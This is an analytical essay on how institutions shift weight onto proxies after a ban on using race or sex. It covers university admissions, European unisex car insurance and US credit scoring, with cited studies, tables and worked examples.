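Berkeley's new weights caused no clear academic loss, at least by the measure Backes used. They lowered the average SAT scores of the students the model would admit and raised their average school grades, but left their predicted first-year college grades almost unchanged. Perhaps the old weights were not the best ones for predicting college grades. There is also little sign that students reduced their effort. After the ban, Californians' verbal SAT scores rose by at most 0.06 of a standard deviation relative to other states, and the estimates for school grades depend on how the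 analysis treats earlier trends.

Yagan (2014), in *Supply vs. Demand under an Affirmative Action Ban*, found a larger offset at the law schools of Berkeley and UCLA. The data covered applications from students of a single elite college, so Yagan could adjust for changes in who applied. The law schools admitted 61% of the Black applicants in this sample before the ban and 31% afterwards. If they had applied their pre-ban standards for white applicants to this group, they would have admitted 8%. They therefore kept 23 of the 53 percentage points that direct preference had provided, or about 43%. The sample includes only 185 applications from Black students to the two schools, though the effects are large enough to detect.

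Besides reweighting the information they already had, the law schools began collecting more. Before the ban, Berkeley's law school offered ten short prompts for the personal statement, eight of which did not mention diversity or disadvantage. It replaced them all with one that invited applicants to discuss what they would add to the diversity of the class and any history of disadvantage. In 1998 it added a page of questions, including whether a single parent had raised the applicant. From 2001 UCLA's law school gave preference to applicants interested in its Critical Race Studies programme. Collecting such information is closer to reconstructing race as a factor than to reweighting the existing factors. It also makes the 31% hard to interpret, because an officer who reads about an applicant's background may learn the applicant's race and use it directly.

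### When a court checks the weights

In these accounts, the ban and the universities' continuing goal are enough to explain the reweighting. *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets* (Zitzewitz, 2025) adds a hypothetical court that inspects a college's admission decisions. The court adjusts for applicants' other characteristics and requires that race have no remaining effect. A college passes if it admits the number of minority students predicted from those characteristics.

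In the example above, minority applicants make up 10% of the first two rows and 60% of the third. A court would expect the class chosen with race visible to include 8 + 1 + 6 = 15 minority students. It includes 20, so the college fails. The class chosen blind should include 8 + 12 = 20, and it does, so the college passes, even though it pursued the same target and its academic loss was twice as large. Under this kind of inspection, a college that wants more minority students has to favour applicants whose records resemble those of minority applicants. This is the clearest argument in the admissions literature that inspection itself could push a decision-maker towards proxies.

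Stricter inspection may make the distortion worse. In the simulations by Fryer and colleagues, most of the information about race came from the racial make-up of applicants' neighbourhoods. Zitzewitz expects courts to reject such a close proxy, which would leave colleges with weaker ones that require larger changes to reach the same target. By Fryer and colleagues' figures, blind preference causes about three times as much distortion as direct preference. In Zitzewitz's simulations for UCLA, which exclude neighbourhood, the ratio is around fifteen.

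It is much less clear whether UCLA was responding to inspection. In 2006, protesters objected to how few Black students UCLA enrolled. Its chancellor urged the admissions committee to quickly adopt "holistic" review, in which readers judge the whole application together. Zitzewitz compared 2004–06 with 2007–09 and found that the Black share of admitted students rose from 2.3% to 3.7%, the weight on test scores fell by 43%, and the weight on grades rose by 28%. Among applicants with similar academic records and family backgrounds, those whose characteristics predicted a higher chance of being Black became more likely to get in.

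But Proposition 209 applied in both periods, and the difference between them was the pressure to admit more Black students. The advantage associated with actually being Black also roughly doubled, which would have been reckless if UCLA had expected a court to run Zitzewitz's test, though some of that advantage may reflect essays or other material missing from the data. Researchers obtained the records through public records requests, so outsiders could eventually inspect the decisions, but there is little evidence that UCLA decided differently because of this. Yagan similarly describes law school admissions as the work of a few people applying subjective criteria "with little transparency".

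After Proposition 209 passed, UC stopped sending applicants' answers about race to admissions offices, and its president asked how to find new, lawful paths to diversity. This is evidence that the university adapted to the ban. None of these studies separates the effect of inspection from the effect of the ban by comparing universities with the same ban and diversity goal but different chances of an outside audit.

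Holistic review raised minority enrolment much less than the affirmative action that the ban ended. The UC Office of the President's *Research and Analyses on the Impact of Proposition 209 in California* cites Bleemer's estimate that holistic review raised minority enrolment by about 10% at each campus that adopted it. Bleemer estimates that affirmative action had raised minority enrolment by more than 60% at Berkeley and UCLA.

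### The Texas rule that anyone can read

Texas responded to *Hopwood* with a law that guarantees a place at any public university in the state to students who graduate in the top 10% of their class at a Texas public high school. These students are admitted on class rank alone, regardless of their SAT scores. The rule doesn't mention race, but it can still raise minority admissions because some high schools have mostly minority students and each school has its own top 10%.

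Researchers have to estimate Berkeley's weights from thousands of decisions, but anyone can read the Texas rule. The Texas legislature still chose its criterion with race in mind.

A public rule is also easier for applicants to exploit. Two studies that Backes summarises found that some Texas students moved to weaker high schools after the law passed, presumably because the top 10% was easier to reach there. Backes also cites research by Mark Long showing that percentage plans offset part of the fall in minority enrolment at some universities, so, as in California, the substitute worked less well than considering race directly.

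### Disadvantage as a proxy and as an aim

The Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions nationally in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). It left universities free to consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, "be it through discrimination, inspiration, or otherwise". Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a Native American applicant who has faced and overcome discrimination. A university may reward the courage this took but not the applicant's race. A dishonest university could reward the applicant's race and later say it had rewarded the courage. The Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", but enforcing this requires determining why an admissions officer favored an essay. Trial judges face much the same problem when they decide whether a prosecutor's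 reason for striking a juror is genuine.

Criteria such as family income are harder to judge, because a university can have good reasons for using them that are unrelated to race. According to Yagan, California's ban allows a university to use a criterion that correlates with race if it can defend that criterion on non-racial grounds. Low family income qualifies because widening access for poorer students is a reasonable aim, but membership of a Black student organisation almost certainly would not.

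A dispute over a Virginia high school tested how far this reasoning extends when officials also want more diversity. In 2020 Fairfax County dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology and reserved places for top students from each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the policy, finding that the board had not adopted it to harm Asian American applicants. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting. Attorney General Bondi's July 2025 memorandum is stricter because it also condemns neutral criteria chosen to *help* a racial group, but it states the Justice Department's view and does not overrule the court.

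It is suspicious that universities that say they simply care about disadvantage gave poverty more weight just after the ban, since it would have been just as good a reason to favour an applicant before. UCLA's later changes look worse, because when it wanted more Black students, it cut the weight on low family income and parental education by almost two-thirds. Black applicants to UCLA were often from middle-income families, and at most levels of maths score their share was highest in the middle income band. Favouring poor applicants was therefore not an effective way to admit more Black students.

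Defenders of these policies have a reasonable explanation for the timing. Preferences by race had also helped many disadvantaged students, so a university that lost them might put more weight on income to keep helping such students, even if it had no interest in race. UCLA also began to give more credit to applicants from low-performing high schools, so it may have decided that a weak school was a better sign of disadvantage than a low income. Some policies also plainly help many students outside under-represented groups. Since 2001 UC has guaranteed places to the top 4% of students at each California high school. According to the UC Office of the President, two-thirds of the students this guarantee brought to four of its campuses came from families with below-median incomes, while only about a third belonged to under-represented groups.

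Fagan would avoid arguing over motives by comparing policies. If two admissions formulas achieve a lawful goal equally well, the university would have to use the one that relies less on proxies for race. This would rule out a criterion that adds nothing except information about race. But it would not settle the dispute over income or school quality, because the result depends on what the university is allowed to count as its goal. For example, a preference for poor applicants performs badly if the only goal is high grades, but well if the goal includes educating poor students.

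## Car insurance in Europe after prices could no longer depend on sex

Universities that lost racial preferences changed their other weights because they still wanted a racially mixed class. European car insurers, which lost the right to price by sex in December 2012, wanted premiums that matched the claims they expected to pay, not a particular mix of men and women. They kept fitting formulas to claims records, now without the column for sex. Proxies for sex could appear in those formulas even if nobody wanted them.

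### The Test-Achats ruling

Until then, an exception in the EU's Gender Directive of 2004 had allowed pricing by sex. *Unisex Insurance Pricing* (Schmeiser, Störmer and Wagner, 2014) quotes the directive's general rule that the use of sex in calculating premiums must not "result in differences in individuals' premiums and benefits". But member states could permit proportionate differences if sex was a determining factor in the risk and accurate statistics supported this. States that did so had to ensure that those statistics were published.

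Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and the case went to the European Court of Justice. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary, *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and others*, Advocate General Kokott advised the court that insurers were using sex as "a kind of substitute criterion for other distinguishing features". On this view, sex was already a proxy for things that insurers found harder to measure, such as the habits and economic circumstances that heavily influence life expectancy.

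In March 2011 the court ruled on the narrower ground that the exception had no end date and so could defeat the directive's purpose indefinitely. It declared the exception invalid from 21 December 2012.

The law clearly banned pricing by sex but was less clear about factors correlated with sex. Pinsent Masons warned that charging builders more because they crash more might be indirect discrimination, since most builders are men. It also warned that using shoe size as a direct proxy for sex would be unlawful. The European Commission's guidelines of December 2011 accepted factors that affect risk in their own right, so insurers could still charge more for powerful engines, even though men drive more of the powerful cars.

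### What economists expected

The consultancy Oxera predicted the refitting problem in detail. Its *Gender and insurance* (2011) draws on a study for the Association of British Insurers, and the German insurers' association commissioned a second study. Both associations had an interest in keeping prices based on sex, but readers can check the arithmetic. In Oxera's hypothetical example, an insurer has 100 male and 100 female customers, and the men tend to drive bigger cars.

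| Car | Women's price before | Men's price before | Women's share of drivers | Price after refitting | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-litre | £1,000 | £1,500 | 70% | £1,150 | £1,250 |
| 3-litre | £2,000 | £3,000 | 30% | £2,700 | £2,500 |

Before the ban, a driver of either sex pays twice as much to insure the bigger car. After the pricing model is refitted without sex, the bigger car costs 2.35 times as much to insure, because its price now includes part of the extra that men used to be charged. The average man's premium falls from £2,550 to £2,235 and the average woman's rises from £1,300 to £1,615, so the gap between them shrinks from £1,250 to £620.

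Oxera also imagined that men drive 80% of red cars and women 80% of blue ones. Even if colour had no effect on claims, the ban would give the insurer a new reason to ask about it.

In its study for the German insurers, summarised in December 2011, Oxera forecast that 20-year-old women would pay at least 11% more for car insurance. It also examined the Netherlands, which had required unisex car insurance since 2008. Dutch 20-year-olds paid about 80% more than 40-year-olds. In countries that still priced by sex, 20-year-old men paid 60–70% more than 40-year-old men, and 20-year-old women paid 35–40% more than 40-year-old women. Oxera took this as a sign that unisex prices end up close to the old male price. But 80% is above even the 60–70% for men, so no blend of male and female prices would produce it. Either unisex pricing made insurance more expensive for all young drivers, or Dutch insurers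 charged the young more for some other reason, and a comparison of countries at one date can't show which.

The British government expected women drivers to pay over £900 million more a year, according to Pinsent Masons' *Female motorists face £900m hike in annual insurance premiums, Government says*.

### Quotes before and after the ban

The simplest way to check whether insurers stopped pricing by sex is to request quotes for a man and a woman who are otherwise identical. Oxera's *‘Equality’ in insurance pricing* (2013) compares such quotes from price comparison websites in early and late December 2012, using the three most competitive quotes for one typical driver and car. In Germany, Italy and the UK, young women's premiums rose, and the new unisex prices were mostly between the old male and female ones. Life insurance and pension annuities showed a similar pattern. The test covers only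 one kind of customer per product, but it suggests that insurers obeyed the ban on using sex directly.

The average man still paid more than the average woman. The longest British series comes from the comparison site Confused.com and the consultancy Towers Watson, who average millions of quotes for comprehensive cover:

| Date | Men | Women | Gap | Extra paid by men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2012 (before the ban) | £807 | £695 | £112 | 16% |
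| Second quarter of 2013 | – | – | £27 | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2013 | £671 | £610 | £61 | 10% |
| Fourth quarter of 2016 | £812 | £711 | £101 | 14% |
| Fourth quarter of 2020 | £799 | £718 | £81 | 11% |

Insurance Times' *And the gender gap gets narrower despite premium increases for males* gives the pre-ban figures, Insurance Age's *Average car insurance price difference between sexes just £27* gives the £27 difference, and Confused.com's *Car insurance price index* gives the 2020 figures.

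The gap passed £100 at the end of 2016, but it was still slightly smaller than before the ban, both in pounds and as a percentage. The right baseline for judging the ban is the £112 from just before it, or the £110 that The Independent's *Car insurance costs fall, but men still paying more* gives for earlier in 2012. Press reports concluded that the gap had widened in spite of the ban because they compared it with the £27, the low point after the ban took effect. The gap had widened only since 2013.

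lovemoney's *EU Gender Directive* (2017) has the same problem. It cites data from another comparison site, Comparethemarket, on which men paid 20% more than women in January 2013 and 27% more in the summer of 2017. Both dates fall after the ban. Before it, in October 2012, men using a third site, MoneySupermarket, paid £536 and women £425, a difference of 26%, according to Insurance Times' *“Carmageddon” yet to emerge ahead of EU Gender Directive*. It would be wrong to join these figures into one series, because the sites have different customers.

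The ban had a much larger effect on drivers aged 17 to 20, for whom sex had mattered most. Insurance Age reports that in the year to mid-2013, young men's average quote fell from £3,596 to £2,493, while young women's rose from £1,878 to £1,995. Young men's quotes had been 91% higher than young women's and were now 25% higher. By spring 2026 the difference had risen to 47%, with young men paying £2,076 and young women £1,416, according to Confused.com's guide *Women's car insurance*.

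### Refitted weights, different drivers and a moving market

The gap between the average man's premium and the average woman's can change for at least three reasons. Insurers may give more weight to factors that correlate with sex, men and women may change what and how much they drive, or prices may rise or fall across the whole market.

Car insurance prices changed considerably over this period. Gil-Bazo (2016), in *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?*, cites figures from the comparison site GoCompare for the year to November 2013. Women's premiums fell by £59 on average, and only women aged 17 to 20 paid more, by £9. The government's £900 million increase therefore did not appear in women's bills, although women might have saved even more without the ban. When prices rise generally, the gap between men's and women's average quotes widens. Between the end of 2013 and the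 end of 2016, women's average quote rose by 17%. If men's had risen by the same percentage, the gap would have grown from £61 to £71 with no change in anyone's driving or in any insurer's weights. The general rise in prices therefore explains about £10 of the £40 increase in the gap.

Insurers attribute the gap to differences between drivers. Karl Murphy of Towers Watson said in Insurance Times that men generally drive more powerful cars, and the Association of British Insurers also mentions mileage and driving records. In Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms*, an expert from Confused.com says men are twice as likely to have severe convictions, such as careless driving.

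Data collected by Which? show how much the mix of customers can affect average quotes. In early 2025, drivers who chose the title "Mr" received average quotes of £1,695, against £720 for "Ms", although comparison sites say titles play no direct part in pricing. When a second site, Quotezone, compared people of the same age, the differences were far smaller. At 30, "Mr" averaged £1,127 and the three female titles between £814 and £953. At 50, "Miss" averaged £699, which was more than the £650 for "Mr".

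Still, an insurer can truthfully attribute the gap to men's cars while using those cars as a proxy for sex. In Oxera's example, engine size accounts for the entire £620 gap that remains after the ban. If engine size counted only for its own effect, as in the last column of the first table, the gap would be £500. The other £120 arises because engine size now also acts as a proxy for sex. An outsider who sees only average premiums can't separate the two amounts.

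There is more direct evidence that the weights changed. In early 2013, Douglas of the AA, a motoring organisation that also sells insurance, said in Insurance Times' *AA research shows continued pricing slump* that insurers had "gone back to square one in calculating risk". Douglas expected "legitimate proxies for gender", such as occupation and type of car, to influence premiums significantly. The economist Stephen McDonald compared British quotes for different occupations before and after the ban. He found that insurance for young people in male-dominated jobs had become more expensive relative to insurance for those in female-dominated ones, which is the pattern refitting would produce.

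Inspection probably had little to do with the change. The duty to publish statistics applied under the old exception, when insurers used sex openly, and the ruling did not require insurers to publish their new formulas. The man who talked to the trade press about legitimate proxies for gender also did not seem worried about inspection. Ordinary refitting of the formulas is enough to explain the change. None of this research compares insurers that publish their formulas with insurers that keep them private.

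The ban also gave insurers a stronger reason to measure driving directly. With telematics, a box in the car records when and where someone drives and how they brake and accelerate. Oxera expected prices based on these recordings to recreate much of the old gap between young men and young women, because young men take more risks on average. But if the recordings captured everything about how sex relates to risk, knowing a driver's sex would not improve the prediction, and the recorded driving would not be a proxy for sex. A careful young man would pay less than a reckless young woman. Drivers have to accept being tracked, though, which most people mind more than stating their sex.

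### Fitting with sex and then averaging it out

Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor in 2011, and Lindholm and colleagues in 2022, proposed a way to keep sex out of the other weights. The insurer first fits a model m(x, z) that predicts the cost of a customer from permitted factors x and sex z. It then works out what each customer would cost as a man and as a woman, and averages the two using the same proportions for everyone:

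h(x) = Σ m(x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Here P(z) is the share of each sex among all customers. With the same weighting, every builder and nurse in the earlier example would pay 500. In Oxera's example, the prices become £1,250 and £2,500, so the bigger car again costs twice as much to insure.

The data used to fit the model must include sex so that the other factors don't come to stand for it. The fit can then assign the extra cost of insuring men to that column, and the averaging removes it. If the data leave out sex, the fit assigns part of the extra cost to engine size, and nobody can separate it out afterwards by looking at the formula. An insurer that deletes sex from all its records can therefore no longer prevent proxies, even though it will look more obedient than one that keeps it. Some training methods for language models similarly confine unwanted learning to parameters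 that developers can remove.

The method makes prices less accurate. In Oxera's example, the typical error in predicting a customer's cost (the root-mean-square error) rises from about £362 after ordinary refitting to £395 after averaging. Drivers of 3-litre cars would pay £2,500 but cost £2,700 on average, while drivers of 1-litre cars would pay £1,250 and cost £1,150. A rival that refitted in the ordinary way could attract the 1-litre drivers by charging £1,150, leaving the first insurer to lose £200 on each 3-litre driver. Oxera therefore called these prices "not sustainable". To sustain them, a regulator would have to impose the method on every insurer or arrange payments between groups of customers.

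Even without rivals, the prices in this example would not cover claims. The average premium would be £1,875 and the average cost £1,925, because men drive most of the big cars and being male adds more to the cost of insuring a big car than a small one. Lindholm and colleagues allow an insurer to correct such imbalances by averaging with proportions of men and women that differ from the actual ones. If Oxera's insurer averaged as though 57% of its customers were men, it would break even, charging about £1,283 for the smaller car and £2,567, still twice as much, for the bigger one.

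Averaging also doesn't make men and women pay the same overall. At £1,250 for a small car and £2,500 for a big one, the average man still pays £500 more than the average woman, because men are more likely to have big cars. To remove that £500 too, the insurer would have to ignore part of engine size's real effect on claims.

European law appears to allow the method. The directive forbids a use of sex that results in "differences in individuals' premiums", and under the method a man and a woman with the same car and job would get the same price. The method also brings premiums closer together, which is hard to describe as the difference the directive forbids, though someone could object that small-car drivers would pay £100 more than after ordinary refitting only because the model had seen sex. The Commission's guidelines also let insurers record customers' sex for internal purposes, such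 as monitoring the mix of people they insure. For insurers that hold this data only in a privacy-protected form, *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) offers a version of the method.

### How much proxying is in a fitted price

Researchers have recently tried to measure proxying in a pricing formula without replacing the formula. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, ask what happens to the price when one permitted factor, such as age, changes slightly. Part of the change is direct, because people of a different age have different expected costs even if their sex is the same. The rest is the proxy effect, which arises because people of a different age are also more or less likely to be women. If p(x) is the probability that a customer with characteristics x is a woman, and p′(x) is how fast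 it changes with age,

proxy effect of age = p′(x) × [m(x, woman) − m(x, man)]

As with omitted-variable bias, the effect is zero if either term is zero. The direct and proxy effects add up to the total change in price, so an auditor can measure proxying in money for each customer.

Abootalebi and colleagues tried this on a public dataset of motor policies, using claims for damage to other people's property. Age was the only factor that clearly predicted sex, and its effect was small. Each additional year lowered the odds that a policyholder was a woman by about 1%. Even a forty-year age difference changes the probability by at most about ten percentage points, so no more than roughly a tenth of the cost difference between men and women could enter the price through age. By comparison, the probability in Oxera's example changes by forty points between a small car and a big one.

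The second dataset consisted mostly of categories, which have no slope to measure, so Abootalebi and colleagues placed them in a continuous space. They then split the price difference between pairs of customer profiles into direct and proxy parts, and again found weak but systematic proxying for sex.

These results suggest that proxying can be small in ordinary motor portfolios, but they don't show that it always is. Abootalebi and colleagues deliberately used simple models, and an insurer with detailed data on occupation and vehicles may be able to predict sex far better. Other measures are available for such cases, including a newer one by Lindholm and colleagues, cited in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), that uses the variance of prices instead of their slope. An auditor using the method of Abootalebi and colleagues needs both the formula and records of sex for at least a sample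 of policyholders, because the weights alone don't show how strongly each factor predicts sex.

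## Credit models whose decisions must be explained

European insurers could refit their formulas without showing them to anyone, but American lenders work under both a ban and a duty to explain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids them to decide by race, sex and certain other traits, and requires them to tell rejected applicants why, in what the industry calls an adverse-action notice. Congress meant the notices to educate applicants, who it expected would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient" (quoted in Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*).

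A lender knows that it will have to explain every refusal. If a duty to explain pushes forbidden reasons into proxies, it could do so in credit models.

### How a score becomes a list of reasons

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to give the actual reasons for a refusal, including every principal one. In practice lenders give no more than four. The regulation's sample form suggests wording such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" or "no credit file". A lender doesn't have to say how a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

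Finding the principal reasons in a scoring model takes some arithmetic, and the official commentary on the regulation suggests two ways to do it. Both start from the points the applicant earned on each factor and look for the largest shortfalls. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, the other with all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 200 and someone scores 160:

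| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall, first method | Shortfall, second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 75 | 95 | 5 | 25 |
| Income | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Length of employment | 30 | 35 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 32 | 25 | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 215 | 42 | 55 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces income and length of residence, and the second produces payment history and length of employment. The two lists don't overlap, but both are accurate for the same model and applicant.

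Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone outside the industry knows which methods lenders use. They argue that explaining a decision by picking out a few factors gives the lender a new kind of power, because the lender chooses which ones. They have the same worry about newer, counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have changed the result ("Had you earned $5,000 more, your request for credit would have been approved"). A lender that reports whatever is easiest to change may hide that the decision depended mostly on something the applicant could not change.

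Neither kind of explanation shows why a factor has its weight. Length of residence might predict repayment because people who stay in one place have steadier lives, or because it correlates with a protected trait, and the notice would be the same in both cases. Unlike a lawyer who hides the real reason for striking a juror behind a pretext, a lender can give the real reason in good faith and still be using a proxy. An applicant can't detect the proxy from a single refusal notice, because that requires comparing many applicants.

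### Whether reviewers notice a proxy

A loan officer or regulator sees more than a rejected applicant does. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people who review a model's decisions can tell that it is biased. The 350 participants, American laypeople recruited online, each judged whether twenty loan applicants would repay on time, with a model's prediction next to each profile.

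The profiles came from the lending site Prosper, but the researchers invented a gender for each applicant and arranged the data so that the model would learn to rate women lower. Some participants worked with a model that used gender directly. For the others, the profile and the model included the applicant's university instead, and some of the universities were women's colleges. Both models predicted that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay on time. Just over half the participants also saw a chart of how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction.

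After judging ten applicants, the participants rated the model's fairness. They then learned that it accepted women at about two-thirds the rate it accepted men, which fails the 80% rule of thumb in American discrimination law. Some participants in the university version also saw how strongly each college was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

| What changed | Model's factor | Recognition of unfairness | Women's acceptance rate relative to men's |
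|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation added | Gender | Rose | Fell |
| Explanation added | University | No clear change | Fell |
| Bias disclosed, no explanation | Either | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, no explanation | University | Rose | No clear change |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | Gender | No clear change | No clear change |
| Bias disclosed, with explanation | University | Rose on one of two measures | Rose |
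| Bias and correlation disclosed, with explanation | University | Rose | Rose |

The charts exposed the use of gender but not the use of university. They also made participants more willing to follow the model, even when the participants had noticed the bias. Some participants who saw a chart justified rejecting graduates of women's colleges by saying the applicant "didn't go to a good college". One participant who had been told about the bias suspected that Bryn Mawr was a women's college but did not know how to find discrimination in the charts.

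Disclosure helped most when it came with an explanation, because participants then knew that there was a problem and where it entered the prediction. But disclosure mainly undid the harm the explanations had caused. Participants who had both an explanation and the disclosures recognised unfairness more often than those who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. The gains from disclosure are also somewhat uncertain. Every participant learned about the bias halfway through, so there was no comparison group for measuring how much the second ten judgments would have changed with practice alone.

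Professional examiners with statistical tools would presumably do better than these participants, but if they share even part of the blind spot, developers could benefit from it. A model that used university would draw fewer objections than one that used gender, even if both treated women identically. Developers who built several versions of a model and kept whichever passed review would select for proxies that reviewers fail to recognise, even without planning to. Since the law already keeps gender out of American credit models, the choice in practice would be between obvious proxies, such as a women's college, and obscure ones, such as a combination of fifty spending habits. Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the blind spot but did not study whether any developer exploits it.

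### Better prediction without inferring race

The usual worry about machine learning in lending is that a powerful model will rebuild a forbidden factor, such as an applicant's race, from a combination of permitted ones. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call this triangulation in *Predictably Unequal?*. They point out that a better model can also widen the differences between groups without triangulation, because it can fit the relationship between a permitted factor and default more flexibly.

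Suppose default depends only on how unstable someone's income is, and equal numbers of applicants have low, medium and high instability. Their default rates are 4%, 4% and 10%. An older model that can only fit a straight line predicts 3%, 6% and 9%, while a newer, flexible model predicts all three rates correctly. If half of minority applicants have highly unstable incomes and the rest divide equally between the other two levels, their average predicted risk is 6.75% under the older model and 7% under the newer one. The newer model rates them as riskier, but it hasn't inferred anyone's race. Knowing race wouldn't improve its predictions, because income instability accounts for all of the risk.

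Fuster and colleagues tried to separate the effects of flexibility and triangulation by predicting default on US mortgages with both traditional and machine-learning models. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change to machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market that used these predictions, machine learning increased the differences in interest rates both between and within groups. The researchers attribute these changes mainly to flexibility rather than triangulation.

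This counts against the common assumption that a wider gap under machine learning must come from hidden proxies, but lending models may still contain them. The comparison measures only what the newer technology adds, and the traditional model may already contain proxies of the kind that ordinary refitting produces. Mortgage records also consist mostly of conventional financial information, whereas Prince and Schwarcz predicted that proxies would multiply in models with much richer data, such as people's shopping or social media records, which give a model more to build proxies from.

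### Regulating a lender through an incomplete explanation

A regulator worried about either kind of gap may have to rely on a summary of a lender's credit model, because a modern model may be too complicated to read in full. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask in *Unpacking the Black Box* what a lender will do when it knows which summary the regulator will use.

In their model, the lender wants the most accurate predictions it can get, while the regulator also wants smaller differences between groups. The explanation is a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few chosen variables, and the regulator can require the coefficients to take particular values. The lender's best response is

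score = (part the explanation covers, as the regulator requires) + (remainder, as the lender prefers)

For example, a company might check how a hiring model treats college degrees but not how it treats résumé gaps. The hiring manager can then treat gaps in any way. If women have more gaps, the model may still disadvantage women.

In this model, the lender does not respond by putting extra weight on whatever the regulator can't see, because the remainder is the same whatever the regulator demands. This result depends on the kind of explanation used. Suppose two factors are measured on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.5, and the most accurate formula gives the first a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 4. A regression of the scores on the first factor alone has a slope of 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12, because the first factor also picks up half the effect of the second. A regulator that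 wants the first factor to matter less can limit either its weight in the formula or this slope.

| Rule | Weight on first factor | Weight on second factor | Slope on first factor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| Weight on first factor must be 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Slope on first factor must be 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

When the rule limits the weight, the lender refits the rest of the formula, and the second factor's weight rises from 4 to 6. This recovers part of what the regulator took away, as occupation did when insurers dropped sex. When the rule limits the slope, the lender gains nothing by adding weight to the second factor, because that would push the slope back up. Inspecting the formula's weights one at a time therefore encourages proxies, while inspecting how the finished scores vary with a factor does not. However, limiting the slope does not remove any proxy that was already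 in the remainder.

Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per person. The models predicted whether borrowers would repay over the next two years. No model received the borrower's race, but the researchers estimated it from names and addresses so that the simulated regulator could measure differences. They compared two explanations, each limited to five variables. The general one used the variables that best predicted repayment, and the targeted one used those that best predicted whether someone belonged to a minority group.

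| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Gap in average predicted repayment (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple formula with five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

An inspector could read only the simple formula in full, but it had a wider approval gap than either constrained model and predicted worse. Even the simple formula that the regulator would have chosen had a gap of 1.0 point. Full transparency is not necessarily the best protection against disparities. In the theory, forcing lenders to use simple models makes sense only when the disagreement between lender and regulator is harder to describe than the regulator's ideal model.

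The near-zero figure depends on approving everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repayment. The average scores of the two groups still differed by 4 points, so a different cut-off could bring back a gap in approvals. The simulated regulator was also unusually powerful, since it had estimates of race, knew what the data looked like, and could dictate coefficients to the lender. Real adverse-action notices only list the factors that lowered each applicant's score the most, which makes them closer to the general explanation than to the targeted one. Nobody appears to have tested whether the notices have changed the weights in real credit models.

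### Upstart's own test and its outside monitor

Lenders can also look for proxies themselves. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* defines a proxy much as Prince and Schwarcz do, by where its predictive power comes from. For example, a model that used first names might in effect be using age, because James and Mary were common baby names in the 1950s and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s.

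Upstart therefore tests a variable by measuring how well it predicts default or early repayment, first among all applicants and then within a single demographic group. A variable that loses most of its predictive power within the group is probably a proxy. Upstart doesn't collect applicants' race, so it estimates race from surnames and locations. It tests the variables rather than the finished model, so it can catch a proxy that the current model doesn't use but a later one might.

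The test would catch occupation in the insurance example, because builders and nurses of the same sex cost the insurer the same. It is less suited to variables that are only partly proxies, such as education in Žliobaitė's salary model, which would probably pass because most of its weight reflects its own effect on pay. Scoring variables one at a time can also miss a pair that reveals a trait only in combination, as in Tschantz's example of the two harmless numbers. The company also decides for itself how much loss of predictive power is too much.

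In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart's platform quoted a higher price for a loan to a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Later that year Upstart, the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitor Upstart's model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at lower rates than white ones, and it identified an alternative model that would narrow the difference. Upstart disputed that the alternative was accurate enough to replace its own. The monitorship ended in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to narrow the difference in approval rates.

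The monitor had far more access than any rejected applicant, but its inspection still ended in an argument about trade-offs. Its main findings came from comparing outcomes across groups and testing other models, which an applicant can't do with a list of principal reasons. Outsiders would also find it hard to settle the dispute over accuracy, because a lender knows more than anyone else about what a small loss of accuracy would cost it.

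### Federal rules since 2025

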